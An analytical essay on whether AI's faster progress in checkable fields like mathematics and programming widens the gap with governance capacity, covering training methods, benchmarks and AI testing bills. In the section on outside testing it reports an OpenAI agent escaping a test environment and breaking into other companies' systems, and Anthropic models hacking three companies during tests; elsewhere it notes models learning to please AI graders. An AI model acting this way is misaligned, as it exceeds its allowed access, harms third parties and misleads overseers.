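# Whether faster AI progress in verifiable fields widens the gap with governance capacity

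## What is the worry, and what does it assume?

Artificial intelligence appears to improve fastest at work where answers can be checked automatically, above all mathematics and programming. Building AI systems involves much more of this work than passing laws, running regulators or negotiating treaties. Some people who study AI strategy therefore worry that AI will speed up its own development more than it speeds up society's ability to govern it, leaving society less prepared for each new generation of systems than it was for the last. To counter this, several of them propose funding AI tools that help people forecast, reason and reach decisions together.

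### The terms

A *verifiable field* is one in which a person or program can check answers quickly, cheaply and reliably. Mathematics qualifies when proofs are written in a formal language, because a proof checker can check each line. Programming qualifies when a test can run the code and compare its output with the correct output. The correct answer or outcome in any field is called the *ground truth*. A verifiable field must meet all three conditions. A large clinical trial gives a reliable answer about a drug but is slow and expensive, while asking a panel whether a policy memo sounds convincing is quick and cheap but reveals little about whether the policy would work.

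*Governance capacity* is the ability of governments, regulators, courts and international bodies to understand a problem, decide, agree, act and enforce. These abilities can fail separately. A parliament may understand a danger but lack a majority for any bill, and a regulator may have a clear rule but no inspectors. Still, the other abilities partly depend on understanding. Andrew Askland, introducing Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's essay collection *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), points out that judges, legislators and regulators all apply principles to facts, and apply them badly when they misunderstand the facts.

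*Automated AI research* is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. It ranges from an assistant that writes half the code to a laboratory with no people in it, and writers often conflate several milestones along the way. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three. AI research becomes *automatable* when AI, unaided and at equal cost, can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers. A *self-sustaining acceleration* begins when AI can keep progress speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and computing power. An *intelligence explosion*, strictly speaking, occurs when capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Full automation does not guarantee acceleration, because progress in a laboratory without people could still slow down if new ideas became harder to find.

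### The argument, premise by premise

1. AI improves faster in verifiable fields than in others.
2. The work of building AI is more verifiable than the work of governing it.
3. AI that helps to build AI adds to the speed of AI progress.
4. The need for governance grows with AI capability, and governance capacity does not grow with it.

Therefore the gap widens, *the gap* being the shortfall between the governance capacity that AI calls for and the capacity that exists. The hope for a remedy adds a separate claim:

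5. Funding for AI tools that improve reasoning and coordination can change this.

Premise 1 is about how AI systems learn. Developers can let a model try many answers and reward those that pass an automatic check. Without such a check, they rely on human judgment, which is slower and easier to fool. A related claim, about which fields need experiments, is sometimes used in place of this premise. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to speed up fields that advance by pure reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computational biology, more than fields that need slow or costly experiments, such as particle physics and drug development. The two ways of sorting fields usually agree, but they differ on philosophy, which needs no experiments but has no easy way to tell good answers from bad ones. *Can AI do philosophy?*, an essay from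 Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the lack of any need for experiments as a reason for optimism. A skeptic can accept this point and still ask who will judge the answers. Much policy work raises the same problem, since drafting a treaty requires no experiments but no software test can show whether the draft is good.

Premise 2 says that results are easier to check in AI research than in governance. An engineer with a new training method can try it on a small model and see within days whether the error rate falls. A minister considering a licensing scheme for AI developers can try it in only one country, without a control group, and must wait years for the results. The comparison still holds even though some parts of governing are easy to check, such as whether a company filed its report on time, and some parts of AI research are not, such as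 which line of work deserves next year's budget.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, such as doing well on benchmarks of AI research, from the "broad" ones that matter across the economy, and they allow that AI could advance rapidly in the narrow ones alone. That would ease the worry in one respect, because AI that improves only at improving AI would have less effect on the world that needs governing, but worsen it in another, because such AI would be of little use to the people who govern.

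Premise 3 asks for less than it seems to. The gap could widen with no self-sustaining acceleration at all, so long as help from AI makes AI progress faster than it would otherwise have been. (By Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate the feedback is still too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself, though it appears to be strengthening.)

Premise 4 contains two disputed claims. The first is that the need for new rules follows capability. *AI as Normal Technology* argues instead that AI makes its impact only as people turn new methods into applications and industries adopt them, with speed limits at each stage. If that is right, a leap in what laboratories can do creates a need for new rules slowly, and institutions have time to adapt. The second claim is that institutions do not keep up with the need, even if they improve. MacAskill and Moorhouse attribute this to human thinking, which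 is hard to speed up, and to fixed calendars. Their example is the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine. A key American meeting on its emergency authorization took place almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the Food and Drug Administration must give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings, a period that faster laboratories would not have shortened.

Premise 4 matters most because, given that AI capability is rising, it is enough to establish the conclusion. Premises 1 to 3 explain why capability should rise quickly and address the objection that AI will help governments as much as it helps laboratories. Evidence against premise 1 would therefore only weaken the argument, but evidence that governance capacity grows with the need would defeat it.

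Premise 5, the remedy, is separate from the worry. A person can accept the whole worry and think the remedy hopeless, or reject the worry and still want better forecasts. Premises 1 and 2 also give a reason to doubt the remedy. If AI improves slowly at whatever nobody can check, then tools for governing will improve slowly too, and the funding has to make up for that.

### Three meanings of "the gap"

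Writers on this subject use "gap" for a delay in time (how long after a problem appears does a working response arrive?), for a shortfall in ability (how much necessary work is nobody able to do?) and for a falling share of needs met. These can move in opposite directions. Suppose that an agency has to test new AI models for dangerous abilities, and that both the number of models and the agency's budget grow:

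| | Year 1 | Year 2 | The gap on this measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that need a test | 10 | 40 | |
| Models the agency tests | 5 | 24 | |
| Delay from release to verdict, for those it tests | 12 months | 4 months | shrinks |
| Shortfall: models left untested | 5 | 16 | grows |
| Share of needs met | 50% | 60% | shrinks |

The head of this agency could truthfully report a major success, but a critic could point out that three times as many untested models are in circulation.

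If *N* is the need and *C* is the capacity, in the same units, the shortfall is *N* − *C* and the share is *C*/*N*. The shortfall grows whenever capacity gains fewer units than need does, while the share falls only if capacity grows by a smaller percentage than need. While need is growing, a falling share always means a growing shortfall, but the shortfall can also grow while the share rises. A constant delay can also hide a widening gap. If a regulator always takes two years to respond, and developers go from releasing one new generation of models every two years to releasing four, the regulator goes from being one generation behind to four.

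The best measure depends on the type of harm. If a single untested model could cause a catastrophe, the number of untested models matters, and a rising share of models tested is little reassurance. If harms are numerous, modest and reversible, the share or the delay is a fair guide. The argument above is about the shortfall, so its conclusion is easier to establish than the claim that institutions are falling behind proportionally.

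### Where the worry came from

Much of premise 4 is older than modern AI. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, described a "dilemma of control". Early in a technology's life, a society can still change the technology's course, but nobody knows enough about the harm it will do to justify the attempt. Later, in the words quoted by Genus and Stirling (2018) in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Collingridge traced the difficulty to a mismatch between deep technical knowledge and a poor understanding of what that knowledge does to society, which is an early version of premise 2. His work fits premise 5 less well, because he thought it impossible to predict a technology's social effects early on. He recommended that societies stay able to correct their mistakes by keeping several technical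 options open, preferring technologies that tolerate error, and managing entrenchment. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite the dilemma constantly but neglect much of this advice.

The *pacing problem* is the tendency of technology to change faster than the law and institutions that govern it. In his chapter of the 2011 collection, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, Gary Marchant argued that technology was accelerating while legal oversight was, if anything, slowing down, with legislatures gridlocked and courts moving very slowly. He expected obsolete rules for some problems and no meaningful oversight for others. Askland's introduction to Marchant and colleagues' book gives the example of privacy law, where the technology has changed by the time the rules written for it take effect. These arguments don't depend on AI or on whether a field's results can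 be verified. The newer worry adds the possibility that AI may speed up its own development more than it speeds up anything else.

The idea of a remedy has a separate origin. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that bans on commercially attractive technologies will be broken, and that with some technologies one breach could be fatal. Because people can still influence the order in which technologies arrive, he proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing the dangerous ones and hurrying the protective ones. *Differential acceleration* refers to the hurrying half. Among the technologies to hurry he included superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, partly because it "could advise us on policy". Premises 1 and 2 cast doubt on that hope, because good policy advice may come later than good engineering.

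Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon broadened Bostrom's idea in 2012 to "differential intellectual progress", which puts work that reduces risk ahead of work that increases it. Tomasik took up their proposal in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*, which opens with Isaac Asimov's complaint that "science gathers knowledge faster than society gathers wisdom". The essay also contains an early form of premise 5. Carl Shulman had suggested forecasting tournaments, science courts and prediction markets as ways to improve how institutions react to AI. Tomasik worried that these would indirectly speed up technology too, and that they might accelerate an arms race if only one government used them.

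Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, connected the worry to how easily work can be checked. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), he noted that image generators drew hands with four or six fingers. He thought this could be fixed in the longer run, because anybody can spot a bad hand and developers can always photograph more good ones, and he later reported that the hands had gotten a lot better. He thought philosophy had neither advantage. In a reply to a critic, he listed among the dangers that technology would keep advancing faster than philosophy and leave people without the wisdom to handle it. His concern extends beyond regulation, but he excluded bad economic policies because a society can probably recover from them.

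Dai extended the point to strategy in *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (2026). He wrote that high-level strategy also gets little or no feedback from reality and depends on human evaluation. But he thought it might be significantly easier to train than philosophy, because the target is clearer and the skill is continuous with lower-level strategy, which is easier to teach. This matters for premise 5 because advice to governments looks more like strategy than metaphysics.

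MacAskill and Moorhouse have a similar worry for a different reason. They think AI will likely produce a century of technological development in less than a decade, and they compare the effect to living through the changes of 1925 to 2025 while awake for one hour and forty minutes a day. They expect AI advisers to help, perhaps significantly, but they think human brains and institutional schedules will still slow decisions. They fear that people won't have time to use even good advice, whereas Dai fears that the advice will be bad. Better tools address Dai's fear more directly than theirs, but MacAskill and Moorhouse still want people to build and test such tools before the acceleration arrives.

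Cunningham and colleagues, writing as economists, ask instead whether the acceleration will happen at all. They treat slow institutions as a possible brake on AI, noting that political and regulatory constraints could substantially slow deployment even if the technical conditions for a self-sustaining acceleration hold.

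## Does AI improve faster where its answers can be checked?

Premise 1 depends mainly on a training method called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, which developers use after training a model to predict text.

### One round of training

1. The developer gives the model a task that comes with a test, such as a function to write and twenty inputs whose correct outputs are on file.
2. The model makes several attempts, say eight. They differ because the software picks each word partly at random.
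3. A program runs each attempt and compares its outputs with the correct ones.
4. Each attempt that passes gets a reward of 1, and each that fails gets 0.
5. The training software adjusts the model so that the steps in the successful attempts become more likely and the steps in the failures less likely.

In a common version of step 5, the size of the adjustment depends on how far an attempt's reward is from its group's average. If two of the eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each success counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Developers therefore need many tasks that the model can do only some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

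Training requires a great many checks. If a developer uses 10,000 tasks with eight attempts each, software might finish the 80,000 checks in an afternoon, but an expert who needed an hour for each would take about 40 working years. When the test of an answer is whether a policy reduced unemployment, even a single check takes so long that newer models will have replaced the one in training before the reward arrives. Where experts disagree about what counts as a good answer, the rewards are partly noise, and the model may learn traits that graders reward by mistake, such as a confident tone.

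A check is also useful after training. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich (2025), in *The Shape of Math To Come*, imagines a model that gets each step of a proof right 99% of the time. If the steps are independent, it will complete a 1,000-step proof correctly about once in 23,000 attempts. That might be good enough with a proof checker, since a developer can run the model many thousands of times and keep whatever passes, but without one somebody has to read every attempt. Kontorovich would not rely even on a system that got 99% of its papers right, because finding the wrong one could take as much work as doing the mathematics.

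Yang-Hui He's preferred checker is Lean, a programming language in which a person or a model writes out a theorem and its proof. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Translating ordinary mathematics into Lean took many volunteers until language models began to do it well in 2026. In *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), he considers this one of the main reasons mathematics has moved so fast since.

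### Wei's claim

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), former OpenAI researcher Jason Wei proposed that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He called a task verifiable if people agree on what a good answer is, each check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the results closely track real quality, and answers can be ranked rather than only passed or failed. People can make a task more verifiable ahead of time, for instance by writing an answer key.

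"Proportional" is too precise a word, since neither quantity has a unit. As evidence, Wei pointed to AI's record on popular benchmarks, nearly all of which meet most of his conditions. But a task that is hard to score is unlikely to become a popular benchmark, so testing the rule requires looking at how fast AI has improved at such tasks.

### Mathematics and programming

FrontierMath is a benchmark of hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can mark. Epoch AI, the research group that runs it, added its hardest set, Tier 4, in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a revised version, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. AI also improved quickly at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Kontorovich recalls that no AI system could earn a single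 point there in 2023, and that several claimed gold-medal scores in 2025. About half of those systems worked only in ordinary language, so formal proof checkers can't fully explain the improvement, at least on contest problems.

The best-known estimates of AI progress in programming come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimates the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists estimates of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could do some of the hardest tasks METR had.

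AI has also produced striking results outside benchmarks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, the conversion of a 500,000-line program between programming languages in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, with draft patches. A proof checker can confirm the proof, software tests can confirm the conversion, and working attacks can confirm the security flaws.

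### Work that people have to judge

GDPval, which OpenAI published in 2025, is the natural comparison. According to *DAYJOB* (2026), a newer benchmark of professional work, GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and experts compare the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. In OpenAI's first results, the experts rated the best model's work at least as good as the professional's on just under half of the tasks.

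By October 2026, reported GDPval scores had passed 90. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026), by researchers at Tencent and Fudan University, gives Claude Opus 5.0 a score of 91.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol 90.1. If these scores meant that models had gone from matching professionals half the time to nine times in ten within about a year, they would count against premise 1, because work judged by people would be improving almost as fast as mathematics.

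The two numbers probably measure different things, though. In the same table, a small model trained on little more than text prediction scored 45.5, close to what the best model in the world had achieved against human professionals in 2025. It is much more likely that the newer scoring is lenient than that such a small model had matched the best one. Some real improvement seems very likely, but the rise from just under half to 91 is not a reliable measure of it.

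Models score lower under stricter marking. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tests them on 70 workplace requests from professionals in 13 fields, each with a large spreadsheet and a list of yes-or-no criteria. An AI judge that could open the files marked the answers. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, met every criterion in 38.3% of its attempts, and the median score among 20 model configurations was 19.3%. These low scores are compatible with GDPval's high ones. Each request has about 11 criteria, so a model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently, would meet all of them in only about 40% of attempts. The stricter measure matters more for work like a tax filing, which a single wrong number may make useless, than for a market summary, which would still be useful.

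Legal work shows a similar split. *ORQA* (2026) tests occupational knowledge by asking for the specific provision that a source document implies. Fifteen models averaged 42.2% on its questions for lawyers, although GDPval puts lawyers among the occupations where models do best against professionals. ORQA has at most nine questions per occupation, so the result is only suggestive. But it goes against a simple version of premise 1, because the models did worse on questions with definite answers than on long documents judged as a whole by people. Graders may miss errors in a fluent document that a precise question would reveal. If so, human grading overstates the models' performance, and the true difference between the fields is larger than GDPval implies.

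The newer benchmarks also use harder tasks. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) describes a set of 83 tasks from 36 occupations that GDPval left out. The median task would take an expert 4.0 hours, compared with 2.34 for GDPval's public tasks, and the typical task comes with six reference files instead of one. These benchmarks are too new to show a trend.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to testing pure judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a story in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Wei Dai's worry about philosophy would lead us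 to expect. But premise 1 is about speed, and a single measurement can't show how quickly models are improving at something they still do badly.

All of these benchmarks score the document or the answer, but none measures the results of acting on it, which are the most important test of advice to a government.

### Is AI research itself verifiable?

Some parts of AI research have results that can be checked. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency by how much computing power it takes to train a model to a given level, and they note that the training time needed to match GPT-2's skill at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. A researcher or an AI agent trying to improve on that can measure whether a new method reaches the same level in less time.

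The results of AI experiments are easier to check than to generalize. Nguyen (2026) points out in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that these experiments consist of code, data and models, which anyone can copy and rerun. But different implementations of the same learning algorithm often perform differently, and conclusions about which algorithm is best often change when researchers alter or expand the experiment. A test that takes little compute can therefore show whether a method worked on a small model this week, but it may not show whether the method will work in next year's largest training run, which is usually what the laboratory wants to know.

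The best evidence on how well AI does this work comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November. In October the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian summary of the report, adds two categories of task and a warning from OpenAI that its researchers may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. The right-hand column below is a rough judgment of how each kind of work could be checked.

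| Task | Completed unaided | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring a training run | 79% | Did the agent catch the faults that later showed up? |
| Answering a technical question | 72% | Usually a person has to judge |
| Launching a training run | 35% | Did the run start with the right settings? |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% | The code can be tested, but a person has to judge what it measures |
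| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% | Tests of speed and correctness |

Success does not depend only on ease of checking, or the bottom row would be near the top. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* shows a similar pattern across broader categories, with success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

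This could be consistent with premise 1 for at least two reasons. The tasks may differ in difficulty, since serving a huge model efficiently is hard for people too. The standard of success may also differ, because a mediocre answer to a colleague's question may pass as a success, while code that fails its tests has clearly failed. An earlier OpenAI report of the same name, from September, used an AI classifier to decide whether agents had succeeded and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. So even this record of real work leans toward tasks that somebody could check. A proper test of premise 1 would need monthly figures for each row of the table.

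The work left to people is mostly hard to check. In the September report, high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of agents' output, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. According to the Russian summary, OpenAI's researchers credit people with most of the central ideas behind the company's latest models and think AI is still worse than they are at choosing promising directions. One of them was not at all sure that this would last. Researchers who worked on the initial, text-predicting stage of training also said they had developed some ideas jointly with OpenAI's coding agent.

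Premise 2 therefore holds more clearly for the daily work of AI research than for its largest decisions. Cunningham and colleagues note that human labor could remain a bottleneck, for example because AI agents lack "taste". If it does, AI research will speed up less than its benchmarks suggest, and the gap with governance capacity will widen more slowly.

### Other explanations for the same pattern

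AI may be best at programming because that is what laboratories pay to improve. *How to game the METR plot* notes that many of METR's 1.5- to 3.5-hour tasks were cybersecurity exercises or machine-learning engineering, that METR had published descriptions of them, and that a laboratory can buy or generate training data for any task it wants to improve on. Such spending may well explain some of the rise in METR's figures. It explains less of the progress in mathematics, which has been at least as fast as in law or banking even though research mathematics earns much less money. Laboratories do prize mathematics as a showcase, but partly because its results can be checked conclusively.

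Abundant data is a related explanation, and it is hard to separate from Wei's. Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, suggested that developers had been adding training data aimed at software benchmarks, and that results might be quite different in fields where "direct, verifiable augmentation is less feasible". This is a good objection to extrapolating from software to other fields, but it also describes how ease of checking leads to faster progress. Developers can have a model generate a million solutions to programming problems and use tests to pick the ones worth training on, but legal opinions generated the same way are much less useful until a lawyer has read them.

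A more serious rival explanation comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues that most of what models can do comes from the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict text, and that later methods such as reinforcement learning mostly draw out abilities the models already have. He measures progress by *perplexity*, which is lower the better a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI uses its logarithm, which was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Below 0.8, Pachocki writes, "transformative capabilities" emerged in mathematics and cybersecurity, and nobody had known in advance that they would appear there. As Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* retells it, OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year when it upgraded to a model at about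 0.76 and suddenly got many answers.

If Pachocki is right, premise 1 is weaker, because better text prediction should help with law and policy too. But the same data also provide some evidence against him. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the company's graph as showing little difference in the first stage between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He infers that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the shift to models that reason at length before answering. Olympiad scores went from nothing to gold in that period. The recent leap in mathematics fits Pachocki's account better. Most likely, the first stage raises ability in general and the second raises it most where answers are easy to check.

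It is also possible that AI improves everywhere and people notice only where they can measure the improvement. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's statement that every task in its original study could be scored automatically, which limited how open-ended the tasks were and how much judgment they required. No model at the time succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of METR's longer tasks. More recently, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index behind this estimate consists of tasks that are easy to verify and might exaggerate the real improvement.

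Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* shows how much this selection could matter. Using figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's work, Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his adjustments, and about nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks put the figure more than 30 times higher. Most of this work is programming and research, so the comparison shows that benchmarks overstate progress within fairly checkable fields, but it provides little evidence about how those fields compare with law or government.

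Being easy to check does not by itself make a task easy for AI. Clock readings are simple to check, yet R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* reports that the best model on a test of analog clocks was right 50.1% of the time, against 90.1% for people. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that the tasks models could handle were far shorter when they had to operate a computer through its screen than in mathematics or programming, though the length was growing at a similar rate. Computer use, like clock reading, is easy to score automatically. Wei's rule is about how easily developers *can* train a skill, so these cases don't contradict it if nobody had tried very hard to train those skills. But the same explanation is available for any field that lags, which makes the rule difficult to refute.

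### Making judged work checkable

The best way to separate these explanations is to add better checks to a judgment-heavy field and measure the effect. In the Tencent and Fudan study, researchers did roughly this. They had experts describe how they do a professional task, collected real files that the task requires, and used software to extract facts from them. From those facts they generated instructions and marking criteria. A teacher's routine of testing a class and explaining its errors, for example, becomes many tasks with different test papers and textbooks. Code checks some criteria, such as whether a total is correct, and an AI judge with a written scoring guide rates the open-ended parts from 0 to 10. This produced 16,665 tasks in 40 professional fields, with an average of about 22 criteria each.

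The researchers then trained models to imitate recorded attempts at these tasks, which is simpler than the reinforcement learning described above. A small model's score rose from 45.5 to 73.6 on GDPval and from 5.0 to 21.3 on APEX-Agents, another benchmark of professional work. These gains are large, but the model started with little other training. A second model that had already been through ordinary training rose only from 79.4 to 82.4 on GDPval.

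A smaller experiment in the study bears more directly on Wei's rule. It compared models trained on three sets of 1,000 attempts from the same pool of tasks, chosen by the code checks alone, by the AI judge alone, or by the average of the two. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks with verifiable outcomes, the model trained on the code-checked set scored 14.9, the one trained on the AI-judged set 15.6, and the one trained on the combined set 22.1. The models ranked in the same order on APEX-Agents. Better checking therefore produced better models from the same amount of data, which supports Wei. But the code checks alone did no better than the AI judge alone, which suggests that developers can also train on work that can't be checked the way a proof can, such as a policy analysis, where code can verify the sums and a judge can score the arguments.

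A model graded on written criteria can learn to please the judge, a weakness that proof checkers lack. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as excellent at extremely hard problems, poor at working out what the user wanted, and very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one commentator's impression, but it is what one would expect if developers trained a model heavily against graders that only approximate what people want.

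Developers might not need a way to check answers in every field if skill in mathematics and programming carried over to the rest. Huan and colleagues tested this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). They examined more than 20 openly available models and found that, in most of those that did well in mathematics, the gains had not carried over to other kinds of task. They then trained copies of one model on mathematics alone by different methods. Reinforcement learning produced gains that carried over well, while training on worked solutions often made the model worse at other tasks. This is a reason for optimism, since laboratories now rely on reinforcement learning. But the models were small by current standards, and the other tasks included programming and science questions, which also have definite answers.

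In the Tencent and Fudan study, models that learned from attempts made with one set of software tools did better when tested with the same tools than with another set, even though the professional skills involved were much the same. On Agents' Last Exam, a model trained and tested with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, scored 24.2, while one trained with a different assistant and tested with Claude Code scored 16.1. If a change of tools can lower the score by a third, it would be rash to assume that a model trained to prove theorems will also become good at drafting treaties without much more training on tasks closer to that work.

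## Which parts of governing can be checked?

Governing involves more than drafting treaties, and some of its other tasks are almost as easy to check as code. Premise 2, that building AI is more verifiable than governing it, treats governing as a single activity. The table below divides it into nine tasks, ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to check. The entries are rough judgments, and most tasks mix easy questions with hard ones.

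| Task | What counts as a correct answer | How soon anyone knows | Who could dispute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting public comments | Each comment is in the group where a careful reader would put it | Hours, from a sample | People who think the summary missed their point |
| Finding law and evidence | The source exists and supports the point, and nothing important is missing | Minutes for a citation, much longer for an omission | Opposing lawyers, other researchers |
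| Monitoring compliance | The company did or did not do what the rule requires | Days for a missing report, years for a well-hidden breach | The company, over what the rule means |
| Forecasting | The event happened or it did not | On the date in the question | Hardly anyone, if the question was precise |
| Drafting | The text does what its sponsors intended | At once for a wrong cross-reference, years for a loophole | Courts, and the companies the law covers |
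| Estimating a policy's effects | The difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise | Years, and then only as an estimate | Economists who prefer another comparison |
| Bargaining | The parties agreed, and they missed no deal that all of them would have preferred | At once for the agreement, perhaps never for the rest | Each party, and anyone left out |
| Winning consent | A majority voted for the policy, and the losers accept the result | Hours for the votes, years for the acceptance | The losing side |
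| Weighing values | No answer that all sides accept | Never | Everyone |

So premise 2 is false for much of government work. A developer could train a model to sort comments or find statutes much as they would train one to write code.

In the lower rows, though, the questions that can be answered quickly are usually the less important ones. A mediator can see at once that both sides signed, but not whether they missed a better deal. If a developer rewarded a negotiating model for getting signatures, the model might learn to get them by giving too much away. Lukas Finnveden similarly argues in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) that it is easier to measure whether you have persuaded someone than whether you have persuaded them of something true.

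Some decisions in AI research are also hard to check, but a laboratory eventually finds out whether its next model is better, on measures that most of its researchers accept. Governments have no equivalent measures, so two parties can agree on every statistic about a law's results and still disagree about whether it succeeded. This lack of accepted measures is a better reason to believe premise 2 than the claim that governing can't be checked at all.

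### An example: requiring outside tests of AI models

Members of the US Congress have proposed several bills that would have outsiders examine powerful AI models, in some cases before release. Suppose a legislator has to decide whether to support requiring outside testing before release.

Some of the work of governing can be checked against the facts within days or weeks, such as when the legislator's staff find out what has already gone wrong. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 and published a technical timeline on July 27. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests because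 a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

Records can establish what happened in these cases, but not whether the cases support the bill. All of this damage occurred during testing, so a rule requiring models to pass a test before release would not by itself have prevented it. One legislator might conclude that developers need outside supervision, while another might conclude that more testing by more organizations means more accidents.

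Claims about existing legal texts are also quick to check. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, with state laws in California and New York. For example, it notes that the draft covers only developers with gross revenue above $50 million, and that an event can count as a "critical safety incident" under the draft even if nobody has been harmed. Readers can check the comparison by reading the three texts.

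Public comments are nearly as easy to handle, up to a point. Don Beyer, a sponsor of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, invited feedback from experts when the sponsors published an outline in November, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). AI could group the replies and staff could check a sample, but staff would still have to decide whether one detailed technical objection should count for more than a thousand copies of the same letter.

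If a testing law passes, officials will soon know which developers have submitted their models. The White House has already given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). After the deadline, it should be easy to check which developers have hired auditors, but much harder to check whether those auditors are competent.

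Legal drafting and estimates of a policy's effects can be checked against results only after years. The American AI Security Act, for example, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, with one possible 30-day extension. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a developer could release the model anyway if the government missed its deadline, and would need a new review after "substantial modifications". Developers often change their models, and it might remain unclear which changes are substantial until a court ruled, perhaps several generations of models later.

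Part of the law's effect is easy to forecast and score. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a testing requirement binds only as far as the testing agency has the staff and tools to keep up with new models. So it would be useful to ask forecasters whether the agency will finish every review on time in its first year, and the answer would be clear a year later.

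It is much harder to learn whether the law prevents disasters. Suppose that without it a serious disaster has a 10% chance each year, and that testing would halve this. The chance of ten years without a disaster is then about 35% without the law and 60% with it. Ten quiet years would be only weak evidence that the law had worked, because they would be fairly likely either way. The agency also wouldn't find out if it had blocked a harmless model, because nobody would get to use it, whereas the harm from a dangerous model it had passed might reveal that mistake.

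The remaining steps have no ground truth, or have it only for their less important half. One example is the bargaining over whether federal law should override state AI laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but net-negative as written because it would override so many state laws. Hashim and colleagues found that by December none of the three leading bills overrode stronger state laws. Anyone can verify that the terms changed, but there is no way to check whether supporters of state laws could have gotten the same result sooner, or had to give up too much elsewhere.

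The bargaining is also slow for reasons that have little to do with finding the right answer. As a single bill, the Great American AI Act would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its sponsors split it into 11 bills. One sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the process "frustratingly slow" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

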